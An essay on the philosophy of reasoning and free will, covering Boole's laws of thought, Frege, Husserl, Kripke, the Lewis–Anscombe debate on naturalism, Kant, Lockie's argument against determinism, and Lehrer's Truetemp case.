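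This part of Boole's argument needs only a standard of correctness, so compatibilists can accept it as it stands. An incompatibilist might object that it makes no sense to say Tom ought to have avoided his mistake if he could not have avoided it. Alston used the same principle against duties to believe. But a child who writes that seven eights are 54 has the sum wrong even if nobody taught her the right answer and she had no way of working it out, and we can say so without deciding whether to blame her.

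Boole was inclined to think that the intellect is free. Its freedom, he says, is opposed to the rule of necessity and not to "a certain just supremacy of truth". This view draws on both ideas of freedom. The reasoner is free from necessity because she can break the laws of right reasoning, but they still have authority over her. Boole does not go as far as Augustine, who defined freedom as submission to truth. On Boole's view, Tom is wrong when he argues badly, but he is as free as when he argues well. Later in the chapter, Boole describes the intellect as "redeemed from the dominion of fate, without being abandoned to the lawlessness of chance". He thinks people probably stand in the same relation to moral laws.

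Boole did not think freedom would make human behaviour irregular on a large scale. In his opening chapter he remarks that the records of crime and poverty are surprisingly regular, whereas bad seasons and outbreaks of disease, which have mainly natural causes, seem to follow no pattern.

### Whether mistakes are evidence of freedom

Boole writes in the same opening chapter that freedom appears to be a fact of our consciousness. He adds that it is also highly probable by analogy with what we know about reasoning, and refers the reader to his last chapter. He doesn't set the analogy out formally, but it seems to go like this:

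1. If the laws of right reasoning worked by necessity, nobody would break them.
2. People do break them.
3. So the laws of right reasoning do not work by necessity.
4. So the mind is probably free from necessity.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth does not follow from them. Suppose a gear tooth in a mechanical calculator has worn down, and the machine now gives 11 as the sum of 7 and 5. Its wheels evidently don't have to follow the laws of arithmetic, but they do have to follow the laws of mechanics, and with that tooth worn down the machine had to give 11. To reach step 4, Boole would have to rule out that some other laws make our mistakes necessary, and he has already admitted that they might.

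Mistakes could still be some evidence of freedom if a free mind were more likely to make them than a determined one, but a determined mind would also make plenty when tired or hurried. Many of our mistakes also follow a pattern. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge syllogisms. The participants accepted 71 per cent of the invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, and only 10 per cent when it was not. So people who let Tom's argument about whales pass would probably object to the same argument about penguins. This suggests that mistakes have ordinary causes and are weak evidence of freedom, though it does not prove that any particular mistake was necessary, because someone who tends to make it may still be able to catch himself.

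People's mistakes help us notice that the laws of reasoning differ from the laws of nature, but they would differ even if nobody made mistakes. A bookkeeper might retire after forty years without a single wrong entry. Boole's comparison with the planets would lead us to expect necessity here, but we cannot tell from her record whether she was unable to go wrong or just very careful. Even if she were unable to go wrong, as medieval theologians believed of God and the blessed, her sums would be correct, whereas a planet cannot be correct or incorrect about its orbit. Boole could have accepted this, because he argued that the laws of reasoning would keep their authority even if every thought were necessary. They would also keep it if nobody ever broke them.

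In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that a perfectly good will would be subject to moral laws, but the word "ought" would be out of place because such a will already agrees with the law. The same seems true of a bookkeeper who could not make a mistake. Telling her that she ought to carry the one would be pointless, even though carrying the one would still be how to get the right total.

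### Frege and Husserl on two kinds of law

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "law". In the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege distinguishes laws that state what is the case from laws that prescribe what people ought to do. He thinks the laws of logic are laws of *thought* only in the second sense, in that they prescribe how people should think if they want to reach the truth. But each prescription rests on a law in the first sense, which is not about thinking. For example, if all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air, and this was true before there was anyone to reason about it.

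For Frege, any truth implies something about how people ought to think. Because the earth is round, for example, people ought not to think it is flat. The laws of logic are special only in being the most general, so they apply whatever we are thinking about.

Frege's account explains the authority of the laws of reasoning, which Boole leaves unexplained. Boole calls this authority underived, and says that comparing the laws of reasoning with laws of nature does not help us understand it. For Frege, it is the authority of truth. Tom should not argue as he does about whales, because arguments of that form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

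Boole sometimes writes as if the authority came from the mind instead. According to *Boole's Late Manuscript 'On the Nature of Thought'* (Waszek 2025), Boole held that the laws of symbols, in arithmetic as well as in logic, owe their authority to the mental operations that the symbols express. Frege attacked views of this kind, known as psychologism, because they seem to allow beings with different minds to have a different but equally good logic. Boole comes close to imagining such beings. He supposes that if the basic law of thought had been an equation of the third degree instead of x² = x, people would have divided things three ways rather than into x and not-x. He adds that our being able to imagine this doesn't make the actual law a product of chance or of arbitrary will. Descartes, who thought that God had freely created the truths of mathematics, might have disagreed. Frege wanted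 to know which beings would be right, and wrote that if he met some whose laws of thought contradicted ours, he would take it for a new kind of madness.

Frege's prescriptions are too simple as they stand. Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, argued in *Change in View* (1986) that a law of logic does not determine what we should believe. We can give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion, as the man who trusted the rain forecast did. Nor should we try to deduce everything that follows from our beliefs, because we could go on forever deducing that it did not rain, that it did not rain or Paris is in Spain, and so on. A law of right reasoning therefore has to take account of more than which conclusions follow from which premises, although Tom's argument about whales would still be a bad one.

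In section 22 of the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900), Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, considers the view that the laws of logic are natural laws of thinking, which produce correct thoughts when they act alone, and that errors come from other influences. This is very like the hypothesis that Boole entertained for the sake of argument. Husserl thinks it confuses a law with a cause. The figures that come up on a calculating machine accord with arithmetic, he says, but a physical explanation of how they came up would appeal to the laws of mechanics. Even if our minds worked in a similar way, explaining how a thought arose would still be different from judging whether it was correct. Likewise, he says, psychological laws rather than the laws of logic would explain the thoughts of an ideal person who always thinks as logic requires.

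If Husserl is right, Boole's talk of interference is misleading. The same mechanical laws governed the calculator before and after its tooth wore down. Arithmetic never pushed the wheels, and the laws of logic never pushed Tom toward the right answer, so there was nothing for a worn tooth or another law to overpower. Boole may have been thinking of Tom's *ability* to reason, which tiredness and prejudice can interfere with. Tom might have thought of the penguin after a good night's sleep. But we can't tell which of his habits belong to this ability and which interfere with it unless we already know which of his conclusions follow from his premises.

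Husserl also remarks that the machine does not understand what it is doing. People using Boole's method sometimes had to calculate without understanding every line. Boole allowed x + y to stand for a class only if x and y have no members in common. Waszek explains that he nevertheless held that a reasoner may keep applying the formal laws when a step has no meaning, and that he thought this was as true of words as of symbols. After the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons criticised his system, Boole revised it, probably in late 1863, so that every step could be interpreted, but he maintained that the revision was unnecessary.

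Spinoza would probably have wanted the revision, since he thought a conclusion was free only if the thinker understood why it was true. By his standard, someone who used Boole's original method would own the result less fully. She could still be answerable for it. If a colleague asked why anyone should believe a result that came out of meaningless lines, she could, unlike the calculator, give Boole's reasons for trusting the method or admit that she had none.

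### Kripke on what counts as a malfunction

Everyone would agree that the calculator with the worn tooth has gone wrong. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes this so. Suppose we invent an operation called "taddition", which gives the same results as addition except where the worn tooth changes the answer. The machine is bad at addition but performs taddition perfectly, and examining its wheels more closely would only show this in more detail. We can't settle the question by saying that the machine would add correctly if the tooth were not worn. It would do something else again if we filed down another tooth, and to call one of these conditions normal is to assume what we were trying to show.

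According to Kripke, whether the machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended, so the physical facts alone do not settle it. A designer might have foreseen that the tooth would wear down and built the machine to use the wear, and for that designer 11 would be the right result.

Kripke was more interested in people, whose meanings we cannot usually settle by asking a designer. He imagines a sceptic who asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus" and not some other operation that fits all the sums they have done so far. We cannot answer that they mean whatever operation they are disposed to carry out, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and that definition would make all their mistakes correct.

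We can raise the same doubt about Tom. Perhaps when he says that all whales breathe air, he means that whales and air-breathing animals are the same animals. His premises would then be x = y and z = y, and x = z would follow from them, even though they are false. We could ask him whether anything besides whales breathes air, and he would presumably say that he does. Kripke's sceptic would reply that this answer, too, fits more than one interpretation. Boole's test with 0 and 1 shows that arguments of a certain form are invalid, but it cannot show that Tom's argument has that form.

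One reply is that the machine's history can determine its function even though its present condition does not. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. On a popular theory, pumping is the heart's function because pumping, unlike the noise, explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring with hearts. A heart that stops pumping is therefore malfunctioning, although it still obeys the laws of physics. Likewise, the calculator's function is to add, because the factory kept making that model for customers who wanted to add numbers, and nobody bought one to tad.

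The philosopher Ruth Millikan used this theory to answer Kripke in 1990. Male hoverflies catch females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image moves across the eye. Countless other rules fit every turn hoverflies have made so far and differ only for turns none has made yet. But Millikan argues that only the first rule explains how earlier males caught females and passed the mechanism on, so a hoverfly that turns the wrong way breaks that rule. Boole had noticed that animals fall short of their types, but he thought the comparison with reasoning was limited because nobody could say precisely what a perfect specimen would be. Theories of function have the more modest aim of specifying what a part is supposed to do.

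Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small pellets. Jerry Fodor argued that we cannot tell from natural selection whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because the flies that fed its ancestors were small dark things too. Similarly, our ancestors benefited from drawing correct conclusions about food and enemies, but that may not determine exactly which rule Tom is supposed to follow when he reasons about whales.

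The theory also distinguishes working properly from being right. Suppose a dishonest grocer orders a till that adds a penny to every bill, and one day a worn tooth makes it show the true total. The till has malfunctioned, but the total is correct. Natural selection can produce the opposite case. A hare that treats every rustle as a fox will usually be wrong, but its alarm may be working as it should, because the hare may live longer than one that waits for better evidence. If Tom has inherited some of the same tendency, he may conclude from a noise downstairs that there is a burglar. His mind could be functioning properly, but he may still have no good evidence that the noise wasn't the cat.

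## The determinist who argues for determinism

Boole supposed for the sake of argument that every thought is necessary, and went on reasoning about the laws of reasoning. Some philosophers think that nobody can do this consistently. If every thought is necessary, so is the belief that this is true, and they doubt that anyone who holds that belief can claim to have good reasons for it.

Suppose that Ruth reads a lot of physics and neuroscience and becomes a determinist. She explains her evidence to Tom, who answers that, on her own view, the past and the laws of nature had settled before she was born what she would believe, so her evidence can't have played any part in her belief. Tom is arguing that even if determinism is true, Ruth isn't entitled to claim that she knows it.

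### From Epicurus to Haldane

The oldest known version comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC). In a saying from a collection preserved in the Vatican, he remarks that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, since the denial also happened by necessity (quoted in Zanetti 2019, *Determinism and Judgment*). A determinist might reply that the criticism is necessary too. According to an ancient story, when the Stoic philosopher Zeno was flogging a slave for theft, the slave protested that he had been fated to steal, and Zeno replied that he had also been fated to be flogged.

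In *On Nature*, which survives in papyrus fragments, Epicurus replies that the determinist can keep saying that everything he says in the debate was necessary, but as long as he argues, he credits himself with reasoning well and blames his opponent for reasoning badly. He therefore treats both of them as responsible for their conclusions, although he denies that anyone is.

In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane restated the charge as one about evidence rather than blame. He wrote in *Possible Worlds* that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his mental processes, he has no reason to suppose that his beliefs are true, and so no reason to suppose that his brain is made of atoms. He withdrew the argument in 1954, in an article called "I Repent an Error". He had changed his mind because computing machines obey the laws of physics and still conform to the laws of logic.

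### Lewis's rule

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar who wrote the Narnia books, quoted Haldane in the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947). Lewis was arguing against naturalism, which he defined as the doctrine that nothing exists except nature, a single interlocking system that makes every event inevitable. He compared two men who think a dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other has been afraid of black dogs since one bit him in childhood, and this dog is black. Both histories explain why the man holds his belief, but the first supports the belief and the second discredits it.

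Lewis drew a general rule from such cases. Victor Reppert, a philosopher who has defended Lewis, states the resulting argument in numbered premises in *The Argument from Reason and Lewis's Post-Anscombe Revision* (2006). Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. No thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes can fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid.
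4. So if naturalism is true, the thought that naturalism is true is not valid.
5. We ought to reject any thesis whose truth would make belief in it invalid.
6. So we ought to reject naturalism.

Step 5 concerns what it is reasonable to believe, since a thesis of this kind could be true even if believing it were unreasonable. For example, a man might suspect that a tumour has ruined his judgement. If he is right, he has the tumour even though he cannot trust his suspicion.

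Lewis's argument depends less on determinism than it seems to. He says that each step in an argument depends on the one before and is better for it. He believes that a thought is damaged only by depending on something irrational. He could therefore accept that Ruth cannot help believing Euclid's theorem, provided that the proof makes her believe it. He would not have thought better of naturalism if atoms moved at random, because an atom that swerves for no reason, as Epicurus held they sometimes do, is no more rational than one that travels in a straight line. In the next chapter Lewis concludes that human reason must come from a Reason that depends on nothing else, which he identifies with God.

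### Anscombe's reply

On 2 February 1948 Elizabeth Anscombe, a 28-year-old research fellow and student of Wittgenstein, read a reply to Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club, where he was president. She was a Catholic and saw insufficient reason to believe naturalism, but she did not think Lewis had refuted it.

Anscombe began with the word "irrational". *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) explains that she wanted Lewis to distinguish irrational causes from non-rational ones. When people speak of irrational causes of belief, they usually mean things such as passion, self-interest and party prejudice. Experience has taught us that these lead people astray, just as it has taught us not to look for the snakes that a man with delirium tremens reports. Atoms moving in a brain are only non-rational. They move when Ruth reasons well and when Tom reasons badly, so we can't judge the quality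 of anyone's thinking from the presence of moving atoms. Anscombe held that a causal explanation counts against an opinion only if we know that opinions with such causes are usually unreasonable. The blog post *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) concedes this point to her.

Her distinction leaves Lewis with a dilemma. If "irrational" means something like prejudice, his first premise is plausible, but naturalists have no reason to accept the second, because they need not think that prejudice explains everything. If it means "non-rational", the second premise is what naturalists believe, but the examples of the black dog and the snakes no longer support the first.

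Anscombe next asked what Lewis meant by the validity of reasoning. We find out whether an argument is valid by examining the argument. A stranger can check Ruth's proof without knowing anything about her brain, and discovering that naturalism is true would not make any of its steps invalid. People learn to tell valid arguments from invalid ones by studying examples of both, and a naturalist can do that as well as anyone. Anscombe suspected that Lewis was asking the empty question of whether *valid* reasoning is valid.

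Anscombe's last criticism was of Lewis's assumption that if causes fully explain a thought, they leave nothing for reasons to explain. She replied that an explanation is full only in relation to the question asked. A physiologist might tell us everything about the events in Ruth's brain that led to her saying "there is no largest prime". If we ask Ruth why she thinks so, she will talk about remainders. In Anscombe's view, Ruth is then giving her reasons, not a rival theory of what went on in her head. If they are good reasons, and really are hers, then her thought is rational whatever caused it. This would be so even if scientists could predict every conclusion anyone would reach.

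Lewis admitted in a published note that "valid" had been the wrong word, and that being a cause differs from being a ground. But he thought the distinction made things worse for the naturalist. If people reach a conclusion only because of earlier events, he wrote, the fact that it follows from its grounds does not seem to make them any more likely to reach it. Some of his friends later described the debate as a crushing defeat for him. Truth Unites' *The Lewis-Anscombe Debate* (2010) quotes Anscombe, who remembered a sober discussion of definite criticisms. According to Lewisiana's *Notes to 'What Lewis really did to Miracles'*, Lewis and Anscombe each claimed afterwards to have won.

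### Lewis's second version

For a new edition in 1960, Lewis kept the first six paragraphs of the chapter, replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones, and retitled it *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*. He dropped his description of nature as irrational and started from two meanings of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground, since his staying in bed is evidence of the illness, not its cause.

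The new argument can be put like this:

1. Reasoning is a way of finding truth only if its conclusions follow from their grounds.
2. Reaching a conclusion is also an event, so it must have causes.
3. So if reasoning is to be any use, the grounds must somehow help to cause the conclusion.
4. They can do this only if someone *sees* that they are grounds.
5. Naturalism leaves no room for such seeing.
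6. So if naturalism were true, nobody would reason.

Lewis adds the condition about seeing because a thought does not cause a person to think everything that logically follows from it. A person who thinks "this is glass" usually draws few of the possible conclusions, and often none.

The fifth step needs the most support. Lewis remarks that people treat a causal explanation of a belief as a reason to ignore its grounds, because they assume the causes would have produced the belief whether or not it had grounds. He then asks how a lack of logical grounds could ever prevent a belief from occurring, but it often can. If the street had been wet, the woman at the window would not have concluded that it had stayed dry. We can't suppose that Euclid's theorem is false, but we can suppose that the proof in Ruth's copy is missing a line, in which case she would probably have stopped and frowned.

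Lewis also makes the more demanding claim that what is known must by itself determine an act of knowing, apart from background conditions such as health and attention. He compares this with hearing. If a cold fully explains the ringing in my ears, I am not hearing anything. This view comes very close to freedom as submission to truth, and it shows how little Lewis cared about alternative possibilities, since he wanted the truth to leave the thinker no choice.

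Lewis's claim that a belief must be determined by what is known is too strong as an account of knowledge. Astronomers know that there will be a total solar eclipse over Cornwall in September 2090. The eclipse has not happened yet, so it cannot determine what they believe today. Their observations and knowledge of orbits determine that belief. Lewis could say that they see what the observations imply, and that this implication determines their belief. But then he needs to explain how an implication that holds at all times brings about a belief at a particular time.

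Lewis denies that natural selection could have produced insight. He says it can improve an animal's responses, but people learned what light is by doing experiments, not by having exceptionally good eyes. A naturalist can agree about the eyes and ask why selection should not also have favoured animals that could infer. If she argues that our inferences are useful and so probably true, Lewis objects that this is another inference, which she may not use while the validity of inference is in question. But in the new chapter he hardly questions it. Smilde, borrowing a distinction from Reppert, thinks that Lewis mostly stops arguing that reason might not work and treats reason as a fact that needs explaining. In that case, just as an optician may use her eyes to study eyes, the naturalist may use reason to study the origins of reasoning.

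Anscombe thought the new chapter much better than the old one. In 1981 she praised it for recognising how deep the problem was, but complained that Lewis had not explored his crucial idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what is known. Lewis had asked how the grounds for a belief are connected to the actual occurrence of the belief, and she thought the question still had no answer.

She was harsher in a 1985 talk, later published as *C. S. Lewis's Rewrite of Chapter III of Miracles* (2015). She called the same idea "damnably obscure", according to a reviewer's summary reproduced in Reppert's post *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017). She also discussed the quotation from Haldane, saying that printing machinery wholly determines the marks in a printed book, yet nobody concludes that we have no reason to believe what the book says. *The argument from reason* (2017),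 a blog post that reprints the passage, agrees with her that determinism alone does not undermine reason, but maintains that *blind* physical determinism does. A commenter adds that the machinery printed those words only because an author had chosen them. This objection is fair, because although the example shows that a machine can transmit reasons intact, it does not show that there could be reasons if there had never been anything except machinery.

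Anscombe did not want to defend determinism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in 1971 she attacked the idea that causes must determine their effects and argued that free will is incompatible with determinism.

### The adding machine

The machines that changed Haldane's mind are still the most popular reply to his argument. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 7* (2013) uses the example of computers, which work entirely by cause and effect and yet give the right answers. An old mechanical adding machine is easier to picture. It has a wheel for units and a wheel for tens, each numbered from 0 to 9. To add 5 to 7, the operator moves the units wheel on five places from 7. As it passes from 9 to 0, a peg pushes the tens wheel on by one, so the machine shows 12 and, given the operator's push, could not have shown anything else.

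So a process can be causally necessary and reliably correct. If the operator had moved the wheel on six places instead of five, the machine would have shown 13. A broken machine that always showed 12 would also be right about 7 and 5, but only by luck. Haldane's inference from "atoms determine my beliefs" to "I have no reason to think them true" therefore fails as it stands, because whether I have such a reason depends on how the atoms determine my beliefs. Philosophical Eggs' *Freedom and Critical Thinking* quotes the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who applied this to people. He wrote that true and false beliefs both have causes, and that a warranted belief is one that a person accepts in response to an awareness of the evidence.

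But the adding machine, like Husserl's, does not understand what it is doing. Someone who understood arithmetic arranged its wheels so that their turning would match addition. Ruth, by contrast, believes the sum is 12 because she can see that it must be. Grünbaum's reply depends on the phrase "in response to an awareness of the evidence", and the adding machine does not help us understand what responding to such an awareness involves.

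The weakest part of Anscombe's reply is her attempt to keep the question of causes out of it. A juror might believe that the defendant robbed a safe. She knows that his fingerprints were on it, which is a good reason, but she also can't stand his face. If asked why she believes he did it, she sincerely mentions the fingerprints. But if she would have been just as sure of his guilt without them, they are a good reason she has, but not why she believes he did it. Anscombe required the reasons to really be the thinker's own, and it is hard to say what this means without mentioning what produced the belief.

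The American philosopher Donald Davidson made the same point about actions in 1963. A person can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. He concluded that the reason someone acts for is the one that causes the action. Reppert uses this argument against Anscombe and says most naturalists today would side with Davidson.

A reason can, however, cause a belief without the person holding the belief for that reason. Suppose a second juror hears about the fingerprints, which remind him of a film whose burglar looked like the defendant, and this convinces him that the defendant is guilty. The fingerprints are good evidence and they caused his belief, but they did not cause it *because* they are good evidence. Davidson found the same problem with actions. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope realises that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought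 unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. Davidson despaired of stating exactly how a reason must cause an action for someone to be acting for that reason.

Lewis's phrase "seen to be a ground" describes what the second juror lacks, since he never considered whether the fingerprints pointed to the defendant. But seeing that they do is another mental event, and Lewis does not explain how it produces a belief. The philosopher David Kyle Johnson thinks a naturalist can explain it. According to an essay from Pints with Jack (2023), a website about Lewis, Johnson argues that if mental events are brain events, a reason can be the ultimate explanation of a thought. The essay expresses doubt that this is a genuine exception to Lewis's rule.

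One well-known reason for such doubts is that a brain event might be a juror's recognition of good evidence and yet cause her verdict only through its electrical properties. Similarly, when a shopkeeper puts a green pear on the scales, the pan goes down because the pear is heavy, not because it is green. A compatibilist can reply that the quality of the evidence makes a difference to a careful juror's verdict, whereas the pan would have gone down just the same if the pear had been red. If a careful juror were told that the defendant is the locksmith who installed the safe, her brain would be in a different state and she would not convict him on the fingerprints, though the man who remembered the film still might.

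This is the best answer compatibilists have, and it separates the jurors correctly. But the adding machine passes the same test, since what it displays also depends on what the right answer is. Either seeing a reason is only a much more complicated dependence of this kind, or it involves something more that the compatibilist has not described. This does not help Lewis much, because learning that the careful juror's brain sometimes works at random, or that her power to reason comes from God, would not help anyone understand her insight.

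### Kant on reason as author

Kant objected that nobody can apply determinism to her own judgements while she is making them. In 1783 he reviewed a book by Johann Heinrich Schulz, a pastor who argued that everything people do and think is necessary. Kant replied that reason requires the freedom to think. He wrote that Schulz himself must have assumed, deep down, that his understanding could judge by grounds that are always valid and was not controlled by causes that might make him think something else tomorrow.

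He gave the idea its best-known form two years later, in the third section of the *Groundwork*. He says we cannot conceive of a reason that knowingly takes direction from outside when it judges, because a person who thought she was being directed in this way would attribute the judgement to an impulse and not to her reason. Reason must therefore regard itself as the author of its principles, independently of outside influences. He infers that a rational being must also regard its will as free.

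Suppose a neuroscientist shows Ruth a forecast that she will decide at four o'clock that there *is* a largest prime. She can't use the forecast to settle the question about primes and has to go back to Euclid's proof. Or suppose she learns that a drug has been making one step of a proof seem obvious to her. She will stop trusting the step until she has checked it without the drug, because she can't conclude that it is true while believing that only the drug makes it seem true. Kant seems to be right that a reasoner must take herself to be judging for herself.

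But it does not follow that she *is* free. Spinoza's stone would also take itself to be free. Kant knew this, and explained in a footnote that he was avoiding the burden of a theoretical proof. He says that a being that can act only under the idea of freedom is, for practical purposes, really free, because the same laws apply to it as to a being whose freedom had been proved. Later in the section he says that nobody can explain how freedom is possible.

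Kant also does not make entirely clear what a reasoner has to be free *from*. If an alien influence is something like the drug, which would make a step seem obvious whether or not it was sound, Ruth can regard herself as free of such influences and still be a determinist. She need only think that earlier causes led to her conclusion by way of her understanding of the proof. Kant would have rejected this, since he thought that any earlier cause would leave her with only the freedom of a turnspit. But that objection depends on his view of time, not on anything she must assume when she reasons.

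### Lockie and the duty to reason well

The British philosopher Robert Lockie gave the strongest recent version of the charge in a 2018 book. Like Epicurus and unlike Lewis, he is concerned with what reasoners deserve credit or blame for. He thinks one important kind of justification consists in having done one's intellectual duty, as far as one can tell what that is. His example is a lazy detective who has flattered his way into running a murder inquiry. The detective seals the crime scene too late, contaminates the DNA samples, skims the witness statements, and ends up sincerely convinced that he has found the killer. Perhaps by then he cannot help believing it, but he is still unjustified, because he could have investigated properly. Lockie accepts that people cannot believe at will, so the duties he means concern how they conduct an inquiry. This lets him avoid Alston's objection to duties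 to believe.

Zanetti sets the argument out in numbered premises, which come to this:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise.
2. Nobody is unjustified, in the sense of having failed in a duty, unless they could have reasoned otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is unjustified in this sense.
4. If nobody can be unjustified in this sense, nobody can be justified in it either.
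5. So if determinism is true, belief in determinism is not justified in this sense.

The conclusion leaves open whether determinism is true. Lockie infers that we have to think and act on the assumption that we are free in the incompatibilist's sense.

Joseph Boyle, Germain Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen had made a similar argument in 1976. According to Philosophical Eggs, they held that someone who urges others to accept determinism as the more reasonable of two coherent views appeals to a norm of rationality. Such a norm, they argued, applies only to people who can either follow it or not. They admitted that the norm's authority might be an illusion.

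Compatibilists will reject the first premise, unless the consequence argument persuades them that "can" has only the meaning incompatibilists give it. The fourth premise faces a more interesting objection. In *To Be Able To, or To Be Able Not To?*, Elzein and Pernu (2019) examine a closely related argument, that a person is justified in asserting something only if she could also have asserted the opposite. They point out that such arguments gain their appeal from the principle that "ought" implies "can", but need the further principle that "ought" implies "able *not* to", which is much less plausible. If Ruth ought to weigh the evidence for determinism carefully, she must be able to, and she is able to, since she does. There seems to be no reason why she must also be able to weigh it carelessly. Wolf gave the same answer about Ruth and Euclid's theorem. A determinist can then say that people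 who reason well have done their duty, even though they could not have failed to do it.

Zanetti questions how much the conclusion would matter. Ruth can admit that her belief in determinism is not justified in Lockie's sense and still say that it rests on good evidence or that she formed it reliably. Most epistemologists today accept some account of justification that does not involve duties, and so does Lockie, who thinks there are several kinds of justification. For his conclusion to be a problem for Ruth, he has to show that judging determinism to be true commits her to the existence of intellectual duties. Zanetti argues that it does not, because it commits her only to there being a justification for her judgement, and the evidence can provide one.

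In his preface to a journal issue on *Free Will and Epistemology* (2019), which included Zanetti's paper, Lockie anticipates this kind of reply. He had seen only the abstracts of the papers and hoped to answer them later. He admits that some kinds of justification have nothing to do with duty, but doubts that they could be enough if we abandoned every intellectual "ought" at once. Someone who tells us to abandon them seems to be telling us that we *ought* to.

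Ruth can avoid that trap by saying only that the evidence supports determinism. If Tom answers "So what?", she has little to add. Lockie is right that a person who dismisses the evidence has made some kind of mistake, and that we want to be able to name it. But we can name it without assuming that he could have done otherwise, as we do when we say that a child's sum is wrong.

Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?*, concludes that the charge of self-defeat fails, but that people who deny free will must either accept that we can sometimes do otherwise or give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose Ruth keeps the principle and thinks determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise. If Tom has reasoned badly, she must hold that he could not have reasoned well, so she cannot say that he ought to have. Epicurus said something close to this. She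 can still tell Tom that he is mistaken and show him which step went wrong. He may ask why she bothers, if the past has already determined what he will believe. She can answer that her explanation may be one of the causes through which the past determines it.

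## The thinker whose beliefs were set by someone else

In *On Descartes' "Discourse Touching the Method of Using One's Reason Rightly and of Seeking Scientific Truth"*, the biologist T. H. Huxley (1870) told the Young Men's Christian Association in Cambridge that he would gladly let some great Power turn him into "a sort of clock" and wind him up every morning before he got out of bed, if it would make him always think what is true and do what is right. "The only freedom I care about is the freedom to do right," he said, and he would readily give up the freedom to do wrong.

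Ruth hoped that her explanation would be one of the causes that changed Tom's mind. The Power that Huxley imagined would make him believe only truths, but it might not explain anything to him. Would his conclusions then be his own or the Power's?

R. H. Hutton replied that April with *Professor Huxley as a Machine*, published in *The Spectator*. He argued that anyone who gives up the freedom to do wrong keeps no freedom at all, since the point of clockwork is to leave a clock no freedom to go right or wrong. He also thought that a mechanism that got rid of errors as a sneeze gets rid of an irritant would be a dismal substitute for loyalty to the truth. Anselm would have rejected the argument about freedom, because he thought that God and the good angels are free although they cannot go wrong. The comparison with sneezing is a better objection, because such a mechanism could remove errors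 without understanding why they are wrong, just as people sneeze without knowing what is wrong with dust.

The Power could wind Huxley up in two ways. It could put the correct answers into his head, so that he would say "there is no largest prime" as a clock strikes ten. Hutton seems to have imagined something like this. Or the Power could make Huxley's attention and judgement faultless and leave him to work out the answers. He would then be like Augustine's blessed, who receive their inability to sin as a gift. Huxley did not say which he meant, though he had just called a human being a machine that can adjust itself within limits, which a clock that strikes answers cannot do.

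### Mr Truetemp

In 1990 the American philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, a man who resembles the striking clock, but only in his beliefs about temperature. A surgeon has put a device in his head that measures the temperature around him and gives him accurate beliefs about it. Truetemp does not know about the device and is puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he believes these thoughts.

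Lehrer was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Truetemp is as reliable as a good thermometer, but Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, report a near-consensus among epistemologists that he does not *know* what the temperature is. People outside philosophy are much more divided about such cases. If Truetemp thinks it is 18 degrees in his kitchen, he has not concluded this from anything. He can infer from it that he doesn't need a jumper, and that inference is his own, but it starts from a belief he cannot defend.

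Daniel Breyer and John Greco tried to show that a reliabilist can agree with Lehrer about Truetemp. Bayer (2014), in *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, pieces their proposal together from several papers. On their view, a justified belief must come from the dispositions a person shows when she is trying to believe the truth, which Greco calls her cognitive character, and these dispositions must be well integrated with one another. Integration requires her to own the belief, which she does only if she has taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces it. To do that, she must see herself as the source of such beliefs, accept that other people may fairly credit her with them, and have appropriate grounds for seeing herself this way. Most people took responsibility for their eyesight long ago without noticing, but Truetemp cannot have done so for a device he has never heard of.

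This account makes ownership depend on what a person did in the past, which exposes it to counterexamples. Jennifer Duke-Yonge wrote a sequel in which Truetemp learns about the device, finds that it is reliable, and later asks his doctors to remove it. They warn him that he will have random thoughts about temperature for a while after the operation, but they secretly leave the device in place. He dismisses his thoughts as after-effects, though they are still accurate. Breyer and Greco's account seems to imply that these thoughts are his own, because he once took responsibility for the device. Breyer answered that Truetemp stopped taking responsibility when he disowned the thoughts, and that the warning gave him a reason to distrust them anyway. Bayer then changed the story so that the doctors leave the device in and erase all of Truetemp's memories of it. He now has no reason to distrust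 his thoughts, and he did once take responsibility for them, but he understands them no better than Lehrer's original Truetemp did.

Bayer thinks that a person owns a belief only if they are its author, meaning they are aware of good reasons for it. This is a demanding standard. Alvin Goldman described a woman who reads in a reliable newspaper that broccoli is healthy and later forgets where she read it. She can no longer give her reason, but the belief still seems to be hers.

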